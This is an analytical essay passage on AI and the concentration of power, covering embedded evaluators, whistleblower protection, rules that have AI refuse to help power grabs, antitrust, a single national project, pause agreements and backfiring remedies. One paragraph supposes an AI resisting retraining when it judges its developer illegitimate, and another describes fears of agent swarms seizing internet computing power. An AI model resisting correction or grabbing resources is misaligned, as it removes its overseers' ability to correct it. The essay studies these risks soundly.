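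*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, much as supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI followed.

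The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given them as much access as an employee has, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that audits will have real consequences, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy.

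A company that selects and pays its own evaluators can replace a critical one. If the president's appointees select them, the president gets an inside view of every leading developer. Evaluators who also reported to Congress would be harder for a company or the president to control.

Legal protection for whistleblowers would give employees more power, but it would help less as companies automated their work. In the earlier example, each person in an illegal plan had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If better protection doubled that to 2 per cent, the chance that a plan involving 100 people stayed secret would fall from 37 to 13 per cent, but for a plan involving ten people it would fall only from 90 to 82 per cent. Companies and agencies with few human staff would therefore need other safeguards, such as AI activity records that the people in charge couldn't delete.

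### AI that refuses to help seize power

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, developers could train those systems to refuse too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligent AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

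Amodei's June essay applies this idea to autonomous weapons. He wants them to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders, and suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have an off switch. An off switch doesn't depend on the AI recognising an illegal order, but a judge would need to hear about the order in time. Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and stop agencies from buying bulk data on Americans to analyse for surveillance. These bans would protect people even if every AI system obeyed its operator.

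Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. The word "constitution" could mislead, because a company can rewrite its document without asking voters or a court. Publishing the document helps outsiders notice changes, but doesn't prove that a model follows it, or that the version sold to a ministry was trained the same way. 80,000 Hours suggests testing these documents by looking for ways a model could obey every word and still help with a power grab.

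A rule against AI helping to concentrate power is hard to word. If it covered only illegal acts, it would miss most democratic backsliding, because elected leaders often change the law first. Covering illegitimate acts instead would catch more, but the AI would have to make political judgments. People disagreed, for example, about whether Hungary's new government was right to remove Orbán's president by amending the constitution. If officials had asked an AI to draft the amendment, whether it helped could have depended on how a foreign company had worded the rule.

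A strong rule could also make loss of control more likely. If an AI resisted retraining whenever it judged its developer illegitimate, nobody could easily correct it when its judgement was wrong. An AI that declined to help, without sabotaging anything or resisting correction, would be safer, but a leader could order the developer to retrain it. Who can authorise retraining therefore matters as much as the rule's wording. Requiring outside evaluators to see every change would make secret retraining harder, and better security inside the company would make it harder for an executive or a spy to tamper with training.

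### Spreading money and ownership

Antitrust law lets a government block mergers and break up companies, which would help smaller rivals and customers. It can also reduce a company's political influence by reducing its wealth. But more competition might lead developers to neglect safety, and a president could direct antitrust cases at companies that criticised him. Antitrust cases may also come too late, as the long delay before Standard Oil's break-up suggests.

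Taxes on AI income could keep people out of poverty. Amodei suggests taxing AI companies or raising taxes on capital gains to pay for a basic income, or for accounts that give every citizen some capital. He also wants wage insurance, which would compensate people who had to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for companies that keep their staff. These job measures would give people more leverage than cash would, because people with jobs can still strike.

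The earlier model of a ruler's choices helps explain why cash alone is not enough. When citizens paid 90 in taxes, repressing them cost the ruler 36 and respecting their rights cost 15. If the government also paid citizens 30 a year, a ruler who repressed them could stop those payments, so respecting their rights would cost 45, more than the 36 that repression costs. If the government instead used its new income from AI to halve citizens' taxes, repression would cost only 18. Citizens would be richer in both cases, but the ruler would have more to gain from repressing them.

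The model leaves out good uses of the money. While the payments continued, people could campaign, hire a lawyer or support a newspaper without fearing for their jobs.

Governments could also give citizens shares in AI companies, but the shares might not give them control. If a founder has 15 per cent of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and the public has the other 85 per cent, with one vote each, the founder has 64 per cent of the votes. Even if every share had one vote, millions of small owners would find it hard to agree on anything, and a fund manager who voted for them might become very powerful. Letting citizens elect some of the directors would do more to spread control, though political parties would then compete to run the company.

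### One central project

Some people concerned about safety or China want fewer frontier projects. Katzke and Futerman describe the argument for a single American project, which its supporters compare to the Manhattan Project. The supporters argue that superintelligent AI might give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies have to win if an authoritarian state might build it first. A single project would also face no domestic competitor that might tempt it to neglect safety. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme of this kind.

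Katzke and Futerman argue that this reasoning is self-defeating. An AI able to overpower China's armed forces would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. The project would have to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in how it distributed that power. The United States could win the race and keep the AI under control, but still lose its democracy. They write that, at best, people might have to rely on an enlightened despot.

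A superintelligent AI could audit taxes, watch journalists or replace a police force, which a nuclear weapon can't do. This weakens a reply that supporters could make, that American presidents have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to rule the country. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage rather than arguing for one. If AI improved armed forces only gradually and other countries kept up, the danger at home would be smaller, but there would also be less reason to race.

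An international project might be safer because several governments would share control. For example, each could hold part of the authority needed to run the most capable system. But this would divide power among governments rather than give it to citizens, and if the governments agreed, nobody outside the project might be strong enough to stop them.

Katzke and Futerman would rather have states agree not to build superintelligence at all. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (On the usual reading, their table has these last two payoffs the wrong way round, but only this order fits their argument.) If p is the chance that the other state will hold back, holding back is better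 when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means p only has to be above 11 per cent.

This makes cooperation look too easy. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome. If the state that held back alone got −50 instead of 0, p would have to be above 86 per cent. States would then need strong evidence that their rivals were keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide it, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe in 2026, when the companies with the most advanced AI also sell it to the public.

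### Agreements to slow down

Slower progress would give courts and legislators more time to respond, and might keep the leader in AI from pulling so far ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking developers to stop training their strongest models for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures and that no developer paused. A July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also argued for slower development, and Amodei used the same phrase for his essay that September.

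Amodei wrote that AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power. Besides the embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

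American antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between companies to pause. Felstead explains that courts normally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. A company can pause by itself, but a formal agreement with inspections and penalties looks like a cartel. The inspections and penalties would make the pause work, and would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. The Supreme Court has already rejected a safety defence from engineers, who claimed that competing on price would endanger the public.

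Congress could solve most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, because developers obeying a law would not be conspiring with each other. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, since they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was asking for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successor, and control over the general pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for the first 60 to 90 days a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training, release or internal use of models that passed certain capability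 thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay doesn't specify the thresholds.

Regulators' ability to block a company's internal use of an AI model, as well as its public release, is important for limiting the concentration of power. If they could block only public release, the company might keep using its best model while everyone else waited, which would prolong its exclusive access.

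Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successor's capabilities, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the delay will slow the company by less than six weeks.

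OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but doesn't specify the limits or who would enforce them. It also credits competition with helping to prevent the concentration of power.

An agreement between the leading companies could limit or protect their power, depending on its rule. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If each has to pause for 90 days when it reaches a certain level, the leader will still be six months ahead. If both have to stop at that level, the follower will catch up in six months. Amodei's thresholds fall between these two rules, because a company could pass them by proving that its model was safe. The richest company might do that first, since it could hire the most safety researchers.

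In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before Amodei's November essay. But he agrees that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and a law that an independent agency could enforce against Anthropic would limit his power more than a voluntary deal would. He wants the law to cover only frontier companies. Some existing rules are similarly limited to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost.

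Others want to go further and ban superintelligence. A worldwide ban would prevent the most extreme forms of concentrated power if every country kept to it, but governments could still use existing AI to spy on their critics. A ban would also need inspectors with access to large data centres everywhere, and somebody would have to control those inspectors. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this concern doesn't apply to a pause that includes China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one.

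### How remedies could backfire

80,000 Hours warns that talking about concentrated power could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to act before a rival does. It could also provoke opposition from people who expect to benefit. These risks are a better reason to withhold detailed plans for a coup than to stay quiet about the danger. A president or an AI executive can pay advisers to think about how to gain power, whereas most legislators and voters may never hear about the danger unless someone warns them. 80,000 Hours recommends using less adversarial language and doing work that would be hard to misuse, such as designing audits.

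Checks on companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power. One court found that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk. With the power to block any frontier model, the administration could have threatened the company's whole business.

Amodei thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. His June proposal would let the government block a model only after a third party had assessed it, and only over cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that made these dangers worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. His November list of what outsiders should test for adds national security, a much vaguer category that a president could use against a critic.

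He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI to remain free to sue. A president then couldn't simply excuse a company he favoured, because a state attorney general or a private citizen could still take it to court. Neither measure would protect a company that a president wanted to punish. That company would need published reasons for the decision to block its model, and a quick appeal to a judge the president couldn't dismiss.
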